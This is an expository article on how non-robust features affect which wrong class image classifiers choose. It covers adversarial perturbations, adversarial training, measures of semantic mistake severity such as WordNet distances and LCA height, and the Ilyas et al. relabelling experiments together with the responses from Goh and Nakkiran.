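# Non-robust features and the semantic similarity of image classifiers' mistakes

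## What are robust and non-robust features?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Most are now neural networks. Labeling a photograph of a wolf "dog" is a mild mistake, of a kind people also make, while labeling it "truck" is a strange one. Both mistakes lower accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier's performance, by the same amount.

A network's use of non-robust features may explain why it assigns an image to one wrong class rather than another. Roughly, these features are patterns that help predict the class of ordinary images, but that a very small change to the pixels can turn into evidence for a wrong class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks rely on such patterns simply because the patterns are predictive. How far does the choice of wrong class depend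 on them, and does a network that avoids them make mistakes closer in meaning to the true class? Researchers usually measure closeness in meaning with a hierarchy of concepts such as WordNet, but the definitions below need only the intuition that a wolf is nearer to a dog than to a truck.

### From pixels to a prediction

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a greyscale image as one number between 0 and 1 per pixel, and a colour image as three per pixel. A 32-by-32 colour picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers. The network uses this list to compute a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the network predicts the class with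 the highest logit.

Suppose the wolf photograph gets a logit of 5.0 for "wolf", 4.2 for "dog" and −1.0 for "truck". Softmax raises the constant e to each of these powers and divides each result by their total, which gives about 69%, 31% and 0.2%. The classifier correctly predicts "wolf". Changing the prediction to "dog" requires closing a gap of 0.8 between the logits, compared with a gap of 6 for "truck". "Dog" is therefore often the likelier mistake, but not always, because a single change to the image can move all three logits by different amounts.

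### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for the changed image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) described the fast gradient sign method, which makes such an image with very little computation. The gradient of the network's loss (a number that is high when the network does badly on the true class) shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss, and the method moves every value by the same small amount in the direction that increases it. In the paper's demonstration, that amount was 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. This changed the network's answer for a picture of a panda to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in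 Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts. The mistake is fairly mild, since both animals are mammals.

The attack that produced "gibbon" was untargeted, meaning it pushed the image away from its true class without specifying which wrong class to reach. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong class beforehand and lowers the loss for that class instead. Athalye arbitrarily chose "guacamole" in a worked example with code. A strange label from a targeted attack may therefore reflect only the attacker's choice. Carlini and Wagner treat an untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate substitute for trying every wrong class and keeping the one that needs the smallest change. On that reading, the resulting label gives some information about which classes can be reached with small changes.

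The attacker's perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), caps the size of the change to an image under some norm. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An l∞ budget of 4/255 lets each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image change by up to about 0.016. An l2 budget of 0.5, which Ilyas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, allows a change of about 0.009 to every number, or a change of 0.5 to one number if the others stay the same.

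The standard way to find a strong perturbation within a budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one round of it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t rounds, y its true class, θ the network's parameters, L the loss and α the step size. The attacker takes a small step that raises the loss. This step may take the image outside the budget, so the projection Π moves it back to the nearest permitted image. For an l∞ budget, the projection only requires clipping. Athalye's code clips each pixel value to within ε of the original and then to the valid range from 0 to 1. The attacker then computes the gradient at the new image and repeats the process, typically for ten to a hundred rounds.

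PGD may not find the worst perturbation in the budget, but there is decent evidence that it gets close. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They concede that there could still be isolated, much worse points that gradient methods do not find.

### Adversarial training

The same procedure serves as a defence. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss low on unaltered images, and the result is a standard network. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the loss low on the worst permitted version of each image:

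min over θ of E( max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

E is the average over images x and their classes y, δ is the perturbation, and S is the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates in practice. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. Since the network keeps changing, the attack has to run again at every update, which makes the method slow.

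Adversarial training makes a network much more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. Ilyas and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without it on CIFAR-10. The standard network classified 95.25% of unaltered test images correctly, 4.49% under attack with an l2 budget of 0.25, and none with a budget of 0.5. The adversarially trained network classified 90.83% of unaltered images correctly, and 82.48% and 70.90% under the same two attacks. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) found a similar gain in robustness on five medical imaging tasks. Under attack with an l∞ budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to 0.04% or less without adversarial training and stayed between 57% and 74% with it.

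### The definitions

What does a standard network use that an adversarially trained one gives up? Ilyas and colleagues answer in terms of features. A feature, for them, is any function f that takes an image and returns a number. How furry an image is would be one example. They rescale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that nobody can make a feature look stronger by multiplying it by ten. They consider two classes only, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is **ρ-useful**, for some ρ above zero, if

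E( y · f(x) ) ≥ ρ

The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so the condition requires the feature to point the right way on average, by a margin of at least ρ. A useful feature is **γ-robustly useful**, for some γ above zero, if the margin holds up when an adversary changes each image as harmfully as the budget permits:

E( min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ) ≥ γ

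Because the minimum is inside the average, the adversary picks a separate perturbation for each image, based on the image and its label. A **useful non-robust feature** meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. This definition is stricter than the everyday sense of "fragile", because the feature must, on average, correlate negatively with the correct label after the attack. A feature that an attack only weakens, say to a margin of 0.01, still counts as robust.

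Ilyas and colleagues treat the numbers in a deep network's second-to-last layer as its features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Ordinary training sets those weights without regard to robustness, because the loss on unaltered images rewards features only in proportion to their usefulness.

### A worked example

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task in which the effects of robust and non-robust features can be worked out with arithmetic. Each "image" is a short list of numbers, and each number is a feature. One strong feature equals +1 for the first class and −1 for the second. (In the original it sometimes has the wrong sign, but we ignore that for now.) The other features are weak. Each averages, say, +0.1 for the first class and −0.1 for the second, with added random noise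 of variance 1.

The adversary can now shift any number by up to 0.2. The strong feature falls from 1 to 0.8 for the first class and rises from −1 to −0.8 for the second. It keeps the correct sign for both classes, so it is robust. A weak feature that averaged +0.1 now averages −0.1, and one that averaged −0.1 now averages +0.1, so its values look as they would if the image belonged to the opposite class. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives the general rule for features that are weighted sums of the input. Usefulness under attack equals ordinary usefulness minus ε (here 0.2) times a factor that measures how strongly the feature responds to perturbation. For a single number in this task the factor is about 1, so the rule gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the strong feature and 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 for a weak one.

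Weak features can make a network more accurate because there can be many of them. The sign of a single weak feature gives the right class only about 54% of the time, but averaging reduces the noise, and the average of 900 weak features has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time. If the strong feature is right only 95% of the time, as Tsipras and colleagues suggest, a network trained for accuracy does better with the weak ones. Under attack, the same average is right about 0.1% of the time, while the strong feature stays at 95% because a shift of 0.2 cannot change the sign of a feature with magnitude 1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable in this task: any classifier that reaches 99% accuracy on unaltered data gets at most 19% under attack.

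Real images are messier, but the picture of a few strong signals among many faint ones is still used. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) builds its synthetic test data to that pattern and describes the pattern as an approximation.

### What the definitions depend on

Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes we choose to permit. With a budget of 0.05, the weak features above keep a margin of 0.05 and count as robust. With a budget of 1.2, even the strong feature fails. The norm also matters. An l∞ budget of 0.2 lets the adversary shift all 900 weak numbers by 0.2 each, which reverses their average. An l2 budget of 0.2 can reverse any one of them, but spread over all 900 it moves the average by less than 0.007, so the average is robust although the individual numbers are not. Tsipras and colleagues note that researchers have also studied rotations, shifts and smooth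 distortions, and that the right set of permitted changes depends on the domain.

Human perception enters the definition only through the choice of budget, which researchers set so that people will barely notice the change. Carlini and Wagner caution that no norm measures perceived similarity perfectly. Mouton and colleagues describe non-robust features as generally unrecognisable to people and noise-like when isolated. That may well be true of most of them, but the definition doesn't require it. A faint trace of fur texture could satisfy the definition, as could a pattern unlike anything people see. So the definition alone does not imply that mistakes that come from non-robust features must be senseless.

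The definition also has a known gap. Goh pointed out that mixing a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one yields a feature that formally counts as useful and non-robust. For example, the strong feature above could be added to a random quantity that carries no information but that the adversary can move by 2. The sum still predicts the class, and an attack still reverses it, but all the information in it is robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept the point but reply that their experiments with deliberately relabelled images rule out this kind of mixture, even if their formulas do not.

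### More than two classes

With two classes, each image has only one wrong label, so there is no question of which wrong class a network picks. Ilyas and colleagues remark in a footnote that their framework extends easily to more than two. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) define one such extension, in which a feature returns a separate value for each class, and the conditions for usefulness and robustness depend only on the value for the true class. Mouton and colleagues instead tie each feature to one class and call it non-robust if, after the attack, it correlates with some other class. Neither version restricts which other class is involved.

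One feature can be evidence for several classes at once. The wolf image from earlier has logits of 5.0 for "wolf", 4.2 for "dog" and −1.0 for "truck". Suppose the network uses a fine texture that wolves and dogs share, with weights of 2.0 for "wolf", 1.8 for "dog" and −1.5 for "truck". If a perturbation flips this feature from +1 to −1, the logits become 1.0, 0.6 and 2.0, and the network answers "truck". If the perturbation instead flips a feature that separates wolves from dogs, with weights of 0.5, −0.5 and 0, the logits become 4.0, 5.2 and −1.0, and the network answers "dog". Both features can be useful and non-robust in the formal sense. The first mistake is stranger than the second only because the network weights the two features differently across the classes.

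## How is the semantic distance of a mistake measured?

To compare two networks over thousands of mistakes, such as labeling a wolf "dog" or "truck", researchers need a number for the semantic distance of each mistake. Most take it from WordNet, a database of English words that links each noun to a more general one. *Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) lists the full chain for several classes. The chain for dogs starts at "entity" (depth 1), passes "whole" (4), "animal" (7) and "carnivore" (12), and reaches "canine" at 13 and "dog" at 14. The chain for trucks has the same first four nouns, then branches off at "artifact" and reaches "truck" at depth 11. "Wolf" is directly below "canine", so its depth is also 14.

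### Four measures, two mistakes

**Path similarity** is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of links on the shortest route between two classes, so identical classes score 1. The route from "wolf" up to "canine" and down to "dog" has two links, which gives 1/3, or 0.33. The route from "wolf" to "truck" goes up ten links to "whole" and down seven, which gives 1/18, or 0.06.

**Wu-Palmer similarity** also accounts for how specific the shared category is. It is twice the depth of the most specific shared ancestor, divided by the sum of the two classes' depths. Wolf and dog score 26/28, or 0.93. Wolf and truck score 8/25, or 0.32. Two classes directly under "whole" would have the same path similarity as wolf and dog, but a Wu-Palmer similarity of only 0.80.

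**Height of the lowest common ancestor**, or LCA height, measures distance, so a higher value means a worse mistake. The lowest common ancestor is the most specific category that contains both the true and predicted classes, such as "canine" for wolf and dog or "whole" for wolf and truck. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) defines its height as the number of links down to its furthest leaf. In a tree whose only classes are wolf, dog and truck, confusing wolf with dog scores 1 and confusing wolf with truck scores 10. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) proposed averaging this height over a network's wrong predictions, and most later work calls that average mistake severity.

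LCA height depends on which classes are in the dataset. If we replace "dog" with "golden retriever", which sits at depth 18, the height of "canine" goes from 1 to 5. Mistaking a wolf for a fox, another canine, would then score 5 instead of 1. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) describes an alternative for uneven trees that replaces depth with information content. If every class counts equally, the distance is the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes under the shared ancestor. An ancestor of 2 classes gives 1 bit and an ancestor of 64 gives 6 bits, regardless of how many intermediate categories WordNet has.

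**The superclass share** is the proportion of mistakes where the predicted class is in the same superclass, or broad category, as the correct one. If the superclasses are "animals" and "vehicles", mistaking a wolf for a dog counts towards the share, but mistaking it for a truck does not. CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five. It puts wolves with bears, leopards, lions and tigers in the large carnivores, and foxes in the medium-sized mammals. Mistaking a wolf for a bear therefore counts towards the share and mistaking it for a fox does not, even though the fox is closer to the wolf in WordNet (two links away rather than three).

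| Measure | Wolf called "dog" | Wolf called "truck" | Milder means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path similarity | 0.33 | 0.06 | higher |
| Wu-Palmer similarity | 0.93 | 0.32 | higher |
| LCA height (three-class tree) | 1 | 10 | lower |
| Stays in superclass (animals or vehicles) | yes | no | yes |

In *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022) used both path similarity and the superclass share on CIFAR-100 and found almost identical trends. (They call average path similarity "mistake severity", although a higher value means milder mistakes.) Part of the agreement may be because path similarity falls fastest at short distances. It drops by 0.08 between two links and three, but by only 0.04 between ten and seventeen. The average therefore mostly reflects how many mistakes are very close to the true class, which is roughly what the superclass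 share measures.

### The averaging problem

Mean severity, the average distance over mistakes only, can fall even when a model gets worse. Suppose model A gets 20 of 100 images wrong, 10 of them at distance 1 and 10 at distance 4. Its mean severity is 50/20, or 2.5. Model B makes the same mistakes and 20 more at distance 1, so its mean severity is only 70/40, or 1.75. Averaged over all 100 images, with correct answers counted as 0, the distance is 0.50 for model A and 0.70 for model B.

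Karthik and colleagues note that extra mistakes lower a model's mean severity whenever they are milder, on average, than the mistakes it already makes. *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (2023) gives an extreme example with two models. One classifies every image correctly except a maple, which it labels a rocket. The other misclassifies every image but always predicts a related class, such as oak for maple. Mean severity ranks the second model as better.

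Some published methods have also lowered the average severity of mistakes largely by adding mild ones. Karthik and colleagues trained networks on two datasets with deep hierarchies, tieredImageNet-H and iNaturalist 2019, and counted the mistakes at each LCA height. Two training methods that use the hierarchy had seemed to make mistakes milder in exchange for some accuracy. Networks trained with these methods made about as many severe mistakes as an ordinary network, but many more mild ones. One of the methods, soft labels, gives related classes partial credit during training. As the researchers increased that credit on iNaturalist, the number of mild mistakes grew while the number of severe ones stayed about the same.

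*Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) reports results for soft labels on CIFAR-100. In their strongest setting, soft labels reduced the mean severity of mistakes from 2.35 to 2.21. But the number of mistakes on the 10,000 test images rose from 2,227 to about 3,215, and the sum of their distances rose from about 5,243 to about 7,100.

The superclass share has the same weakness. The accuracies in that work imply that about 37% of the ordinary network's mistakes stayed in the right superclass, the group one level above the individual classes, compared with 40% for soft labels. Yet the proportion of all images put in the wrong superclass was higher with soft labels, at 19% rather than 14%.

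Karthik and colleagues recommend averaging the distance over all images, with correct predictions counting as zero. No earlier method clearly beat the ordinary network by that measure. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* argues that the zeros make the measure favour whichever model makes fewer mistakes, so it hardly captures severity.

*Making Better Mistakes* found that the per-image average is almost perfectly correlated with the error rate, because it equals the error rate times the mean severity. On tieredImageNet-H, an ordinary network had an error rate of 31.58% and a mean severity of 6.97, for a per-image average of 2.20. Barz and Denzler's earlier hierarchy-based method had an error rate of 41.53% and a mean severity of 6.69, for an average of 2.78. Its average was higher because its error rate was almost a third higher, while its severity was only 4%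 lower.

A fair comparison gives the error rate, the mean severity and the number of mistakes at each distance, because neither average is enough alone. The problem with model B would be obvious from the counts at each distance.

In *Hier-COS*, Sani and Anand (2025) prefer a single score, which compares a network's whole ranking of the classes with the ranking the hierarchy implies. On CIFAR-100, their own method raises this score from 0.54 to 0.93, while mean severity falls only from 2.33 to 2.21. Most of the gain must therefore come from the order of the classes below the top prediction. When the score covers only the top prediction, it equals accuracy, so it helps little in studying which wrong class a network picks.

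The averaging problem matters a great deal when comparing standard and adversarially trained networks, because their error rates differ. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the adversarially trained network of Ilyas and colleagues made almost twice as many mistakes as the standard one. Those extra mistakes would lower its mean severity if they were mild and raise it if they were severe, even if the two networks' mistakes were equally severe on the images that both get wrong. Comparing the networks only on those images would remove this distortion.

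### What would chance produce?

A network that picked its wrong answers at random would still sometimes choose a class in the correct superclass. On CIFAR-100, 4 of the 99 wrong classes share the true superclass, so the chance level is about 4%. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) divides CIFAR-10 into six animal classes and four transportation classes. With this division, a random mistake stays in the correct superclass 5 times in 9 for animal images and 3 times in 9 for vehicle images, or about 47% of the time overall. If 40% of a network's mistakes stay in the correct superclass, that is about ten times the chance level on CIFAR-100 but below the chance level on CIFAR-10.

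Uniform guessing may also be the wrong baseline. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network answers "dog" whenever its confidence is low, and the images it gets wrong are spread evenly over the other nine classes. Its superclass share is 56%, which looks better than chance, although its mistakes don't reflect which classes are related. A stricter baseline would shuffle the network's wrong answers among the misclassified images.

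Distances also have a chance level, which depends on the shape of the tree. In tieredImageNet-H, most classes have no other class at LCA height 1, so even the mildest possible mistake on those classes scores above 1. This helps explain why mean severity is around 7 there and only 2.35 on CIFAR-100. In FGVC-Aircraft, the largest possible distance is 3, and Sani and Anand report that 13 of the 100 classes have no other class closer than that, so every mistake on those 13 gets the same score.

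### Do two observers err on the same images?

Error consistency is easy to confuse with these measures, but it concerns which images two observers get wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, define it as

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers, who may be people or networks, agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement is the fraction of images on which observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would agree if their errors were independent, which is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A κ of 0 means that the observers agree only as often as expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they err on exactly the same images.

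If two networks each classify 80 of 100 images correctly and both misclassify 12 of them, they are both right on 72 images, so the observed agreement is 0.72 + 0.12 = 0.84. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and κ is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. If the 12 images that both get wrong are all wolves, κ is 0.5 whether both networks call them dogs or one calls them dogs and the other calls them trucks. A high κ is therefore no evidence that two networks choose the same wrong class.

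A difference in accuracy also limits how high κ can be. Even if the standard network of Ilyas and colleagues misclassified only images that the adversarially trained one also misclassified, κ between them would be about 0.66.

### Alike in meaning, alike in appearance

All the semantic measures above rely on categories that people made for words or organisms, but a network receives only pixels. Semantic and visual similarity often differ. A dolphin looks a lot like a shark, but confusing them counts as leaving the superclass because CIFAR-100 dolphins are in aquatic mammals and sharks are in fish. Lawn mowers and rockets share a vehicle superclass, so mistaking a lawn mower for a rocket counts as a semantically close mistake, though few people would make it. Abreu and colleagues likewise caution that semantic and visual alignment do not always match.

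Still, the hierarchies carry some visual information. When *Making Better Mistakes* repeated its experiments with the classes shuffled within its trees, the distances were significantly worse than with the real trees. If the real trees were unrelated to appearance, they should have been about as hard to learn as the shuffled ones. A small distance between the true and predicted classes may therefore mean only that they look alike, and semantic measures alone cannot distinguish this from a grasp of meaning.

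### Reading similarity from the network itself

Filus and colleagues instead compare two classes by the cosine similarity of their weights in the network's last layer. The similarity is high when the same features count for both classes or against both. A texture that counts for "wolf" and "dog" but against "truck" would make "wolf" and "dog" more similar to each other and less similar to "truck". The method needs only the trained weights, not images.

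The researchers then keep the strongest links between classes and look up how deep in WordNet each linked pair's shared ancestor lies. They did this for eight networks trained on mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes. The average depth was mostly between 7 and 8, compared with roughly 8.4 to 9 for links chosen by WordNet similarity. DINOv2, which was trained on images without class labels, has no classification layer, so the researchers compared its features instead and found an average depth of about 7.6. Networks therefore seem to learn a fair amount of semantic structure from images alone.

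Filus and colleagues treat categories at depths 7 to 9 as specific. That seems generous, because "animal" is at depth 7, and a wolf and a toucan share "vertebrate" at depth 9. WordNet is also deeper in some areas than in others. "Coral reef" is at depth 8, so it cannot share as deep a category with any other class as two breeds of dog share with each other.

The individual links are perhaps more informative than the average. One network linked coral reefs to boletes, a kind of mushroom, probably because both grow in clusters. It also linked coral reefs to the rock beauty, a fish that people often photograph on reefs. Another linked toucans to green mambas, which the researchers attributed to green markings and similar surroundings. These pairs are far apart in WordNet, but each has a plausible visual explanation.

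To test whether such links predict actual mistakes, Filus and colleagues compared them with the classes each network most often confused. They found more overlap in networks whose links were semantically deeper, but with only eight networks, this is suggestive at best. The weights also combine the influence of robust and non-robust features, so a high similarity between "wolf" and "dog" could come from either.

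## Do imperceptible features carry real information about the class?

Ilyas and colleagues altered training images to build sets in which, as far as possible, only one kind of feature, robust or non-robust, predicted the label. They then trained new networks on each set with standard methods and tested them on unaltered images. If non-robust features were only quirks of one network, learning them would not help a new network classify unaltered images.

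### Copying a network's internal representation

One pair of training sets relies on a network's features, meaning the numbers in its second-to-last layer. Take an adversarially trained network and a training image x of, say, a dog. Write g(x) for the numbers that the network computes from it. The researchers pick another training image at random, perhaps a ship, and adjust its pixels until the network computes nearly the same numbers for it as for the dog:

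min over x′ of ‖ g(x′) − g(x) ‖₂

They label the result "dog" and repeat the procedure for every training image, with 1,000 steps for each CIFAR-10 picture. The features that the adversarially trained network uses should still predict the label. All other features come from the starting image, which is unrelated to the label, so they should not predict it. This assumes that the adjustment doesn't change those other features, which the researchers could not guarantee.

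A network trained in the ordinary way on this "robustified" set correctly classified 85.40% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. Its accuracy fell to 48.20% when the images were attacked with an l2 budget of 0.25, and to 21.85% with a budget of 0.5. Ordinary training on the original images gives almost no robustness, so changing only the training images made the network somewhat robust, though adversarial training gives far more robustness.

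As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a standard network instead of the adversarially trained one. The images in this "non-robust" set mostly resemble their starting images, so a person may see a ship labeled "dog". A network trained on them still classified 87.68% of unaltered test images correctly, slightly more than a network trained on the robustified set. Its accuracy was only 0.82% under attack with a budget of 0.25.

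The altered images seem unlikely to simply encode the weights of the network that produced them, because Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when they trained networks with a different architecture. But the non-robust set does depend on its starting images. When the researchers started from random noise instead of photographs, accuracy fell to 45.60%, perhaps because the resulting pictures were too unlike the test images. The same change had little effect on the robustified set, which still gave 84.10%.

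### Training on adversarial examples with the wrong label

A more direct test uses adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues first train a standard network. For each training image of class y, they choose a target class t and use PGD to find a small perturbation that makes the network classify the image as t. They label the perturbed image t, although it still looks like y, and train a new network on the relabelled images. They then test the new network on unaltered images with their true labels.

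They did this on CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 0.5, and on Restricted ImageNet with a budget of 3. Restricted ImageNet has larger photographs in nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. In the random-label set, they drew t at random for each image. In the shifted-label set, t was always the class listed after the image's original class, so in CIFAR-10 every bird got the label "cat" and every deer got the label "dog".

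| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less obvious, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes behind its nine groups belong to "dog". If each of the 203 classes has the same number of test images, a program that always answers "dog" scores about 58%. Training on the shifted-label set does not encourage a network to do this, since at most about a tenth of its images are labeled "dog". Still, the CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret.

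The shifted-label set is the hardest test because its robust features point to the wrong label. A new network can fit an image of a deer labeled "dog" in two ways. It can learn that antlers and brown fur mean "dog", but then it will misclassify ordinary deer in the test set. Or it can learn that the faint patterns added by the attack mean "dog", which helps with ordinary images only if real dogs have those patterns too. The network therefore classifies a test image correctly only when these patterns outweigh the visible features that training paired with the wrong label.

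In the random-label set, visible content is uninformative about the label before the attack, but the attack can make it slightly informative. Ilyas and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can move it by 0.1. Half the images labeled "cat" are cats, with a feature value of 1.1 after the attack, and half are dogs, with a value of −0.9. The average is +0.1, so this robust feature weakly predicts the assigned label. If every dog is labeled "cat" instead, the average for that label is −0.9, and the feature strongly indicates "dog", the opposite of the assigned label.

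To test whether a network trained on the shifted-label set had learned more from the perturbations or from the visible content, the researchers also scored its answers on unaltered images against the shifted labels. The network gave the true class for 43.7% of images, the next class in the list for 16.2%, and some other wrong class for about 40%. So it had learned more from the perturbations.

Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the shifted-label set with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network, whose predictions rarely change under such small perturbations. A network trained on that set gave the true class for only 5.8% of images and the shifted class for 65.5%. With no useful non-robust features to learn from, it learned to give pictures of each class the shifted label, as a person would have from the same pictures and labels.

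They also checked whether the results depended on peculiarities of the CIFAR-10 test images, which researchers have reused for years. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar images, networks trained on the random-label set scored 55% and those trained on the shifted-label set scored 44%.

### What this implies about mistakes

When a standard network calls a perturbed deer "dog", the perturbation has often added patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of dogs, so the image contains some evidence for the wrong answer. A network trained on these patterns learned something useful about real dogs, which would not have happened if the patterns had nothing to do with them.

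*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey of research on adversarial robustness, describes separate evidence. Researchers collected the smallest perturbations that fooled a network and found the main directions of those perturbations. They then projected a dataset's images onto these directions, which discarded everything else in the images, and accuracy barely changed. Attacks therefore seem to push images in much the same directions that standard networks use to classify them.

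The relabelled sets establish less about the meaning of mistakes. The shift rule chose "dog" as the target for deer regardless of what the two have in common, so the results don't show which wrong class a network would predict without an assigned target. They also don't show that every perturbed deer contained dog patterns. A network could learn to recognise dogs from the whole set even if only some of the images contained those patterns and the attack had fooled the original network some other way on the rest. Wallace showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that networks can also learn from wrong labels that don't come from perturbations.

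### How much comes from robust features?

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed an artificial task with two Gaussian distributions, but their claim about real images rests on the experiments above. The online journal Distill invited other researchers to examine those experiments, and published six comments with replies in August 2019. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Goh and Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, each rewrote the relabelling experiments from scratch and reproduced them. None of the respondents reported a failed replication.

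Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much of the result could come from robust features that the attack had slightly strengthened. He took the ten class scores of a linear classifier trained to be robust, and confirmed mathematically that each one stays useful under any l2 perturbation of up to 0.25. He then trained a new linear classifier on only those ten scores. It classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly after training on the random-label set, but only 6.81% after training on the shifted-label set, which is below the 10% expected from guessing.

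Goh gauges the size of this leakage by comparing the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total matches the figure for Restricted ImageNet, and his test used CIFAR-10, where the total was 63.3%. If we subtract the 10% that guessing would give from both 23.5% and 63.3%, robust features account for about a quarter of what the network learned from the random-label set. This is a lower bound, since a deep network could extract more from robust features than a linear classifier can. Ilyas and colleagues got a result close to the 23.5% in their own controls, where a new network classified 25.2% of test images correctly after training on a random-label set built with an adversarially trained network, which should contain few useful non-robust features.

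In their reply to Goh, the researchers accept all this and point to the shifted-label set, which they had designed with leakage in mind. Goh agrees that the result from this set is more reliable. So the 43.7% is better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3%, even though it is lower.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

PGD can lower the loss for the target class by adding real signs of that class. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) gives the example of an attack that makes a classifier label a dog as a plane. The attack might make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran asks whether an attack could succeed without adding such signs.

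His attack uses the network f that it is meant to fool and ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, that differ from it only in their random starting weights. It looks for a perturbed image x that minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term is low when f predicts the target class t, and the second is low when the other ten networks still predict the true class y. If all the networks rely on much the same patterns in the data, the attack can't use those patterns without also fooling the other ten, so it has to find a weakness that only f has.

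Nakkiran tested how often these adversarial examples transfer, meaning that a newly trained network also classifies them as t. He then built shifted-label sets from them and trained new networks on each. He limited the perturbations to 2.5 for l2, five times the limit Ilyas and colleagues used, and to 8/255 for l∞.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Transfers to a new network | New network gives the true class | New network gives the shifted class |
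|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, l2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| PGD, l∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, l∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's attack fooled the original network about 99% of the time under both norms, so the images it produced are genuine adversarial examples. But new networks trained on them learned only the visible content. He concludes that adversarial examples can be features or "bugs" depending on how they are found, and that ordinary PGD tends to find features.

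Nakkiran also built an artificial task that, he argues, has no non-robust features. The images are all black or all white, with slight random noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its classification of nearly all test images. When he stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network was robust. The weakness came from memorising wrong labels, not from anything in the images.

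In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply for the original team that they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone causes them. They claimed that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing bugs won't remove them all. This fairly states what their experiments support, but the original paper's title suggests a much stronger claim.

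They also argue that Nakkiran's result supports their account of transfer. In the original work, they trained five architectures on one shifted-label set built with a ResNet-50 network. The better an architecture did on ordinary images after this training, the more often adversarial examples from ResNet-50 fooled standard networks of the same architecture. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the trend, since they barely transfer and networks learn almost nothing from them. This inference from the data seems right to me, but it also means that evidence from transferable perturbations can't support conclusions about those that don't transfer.

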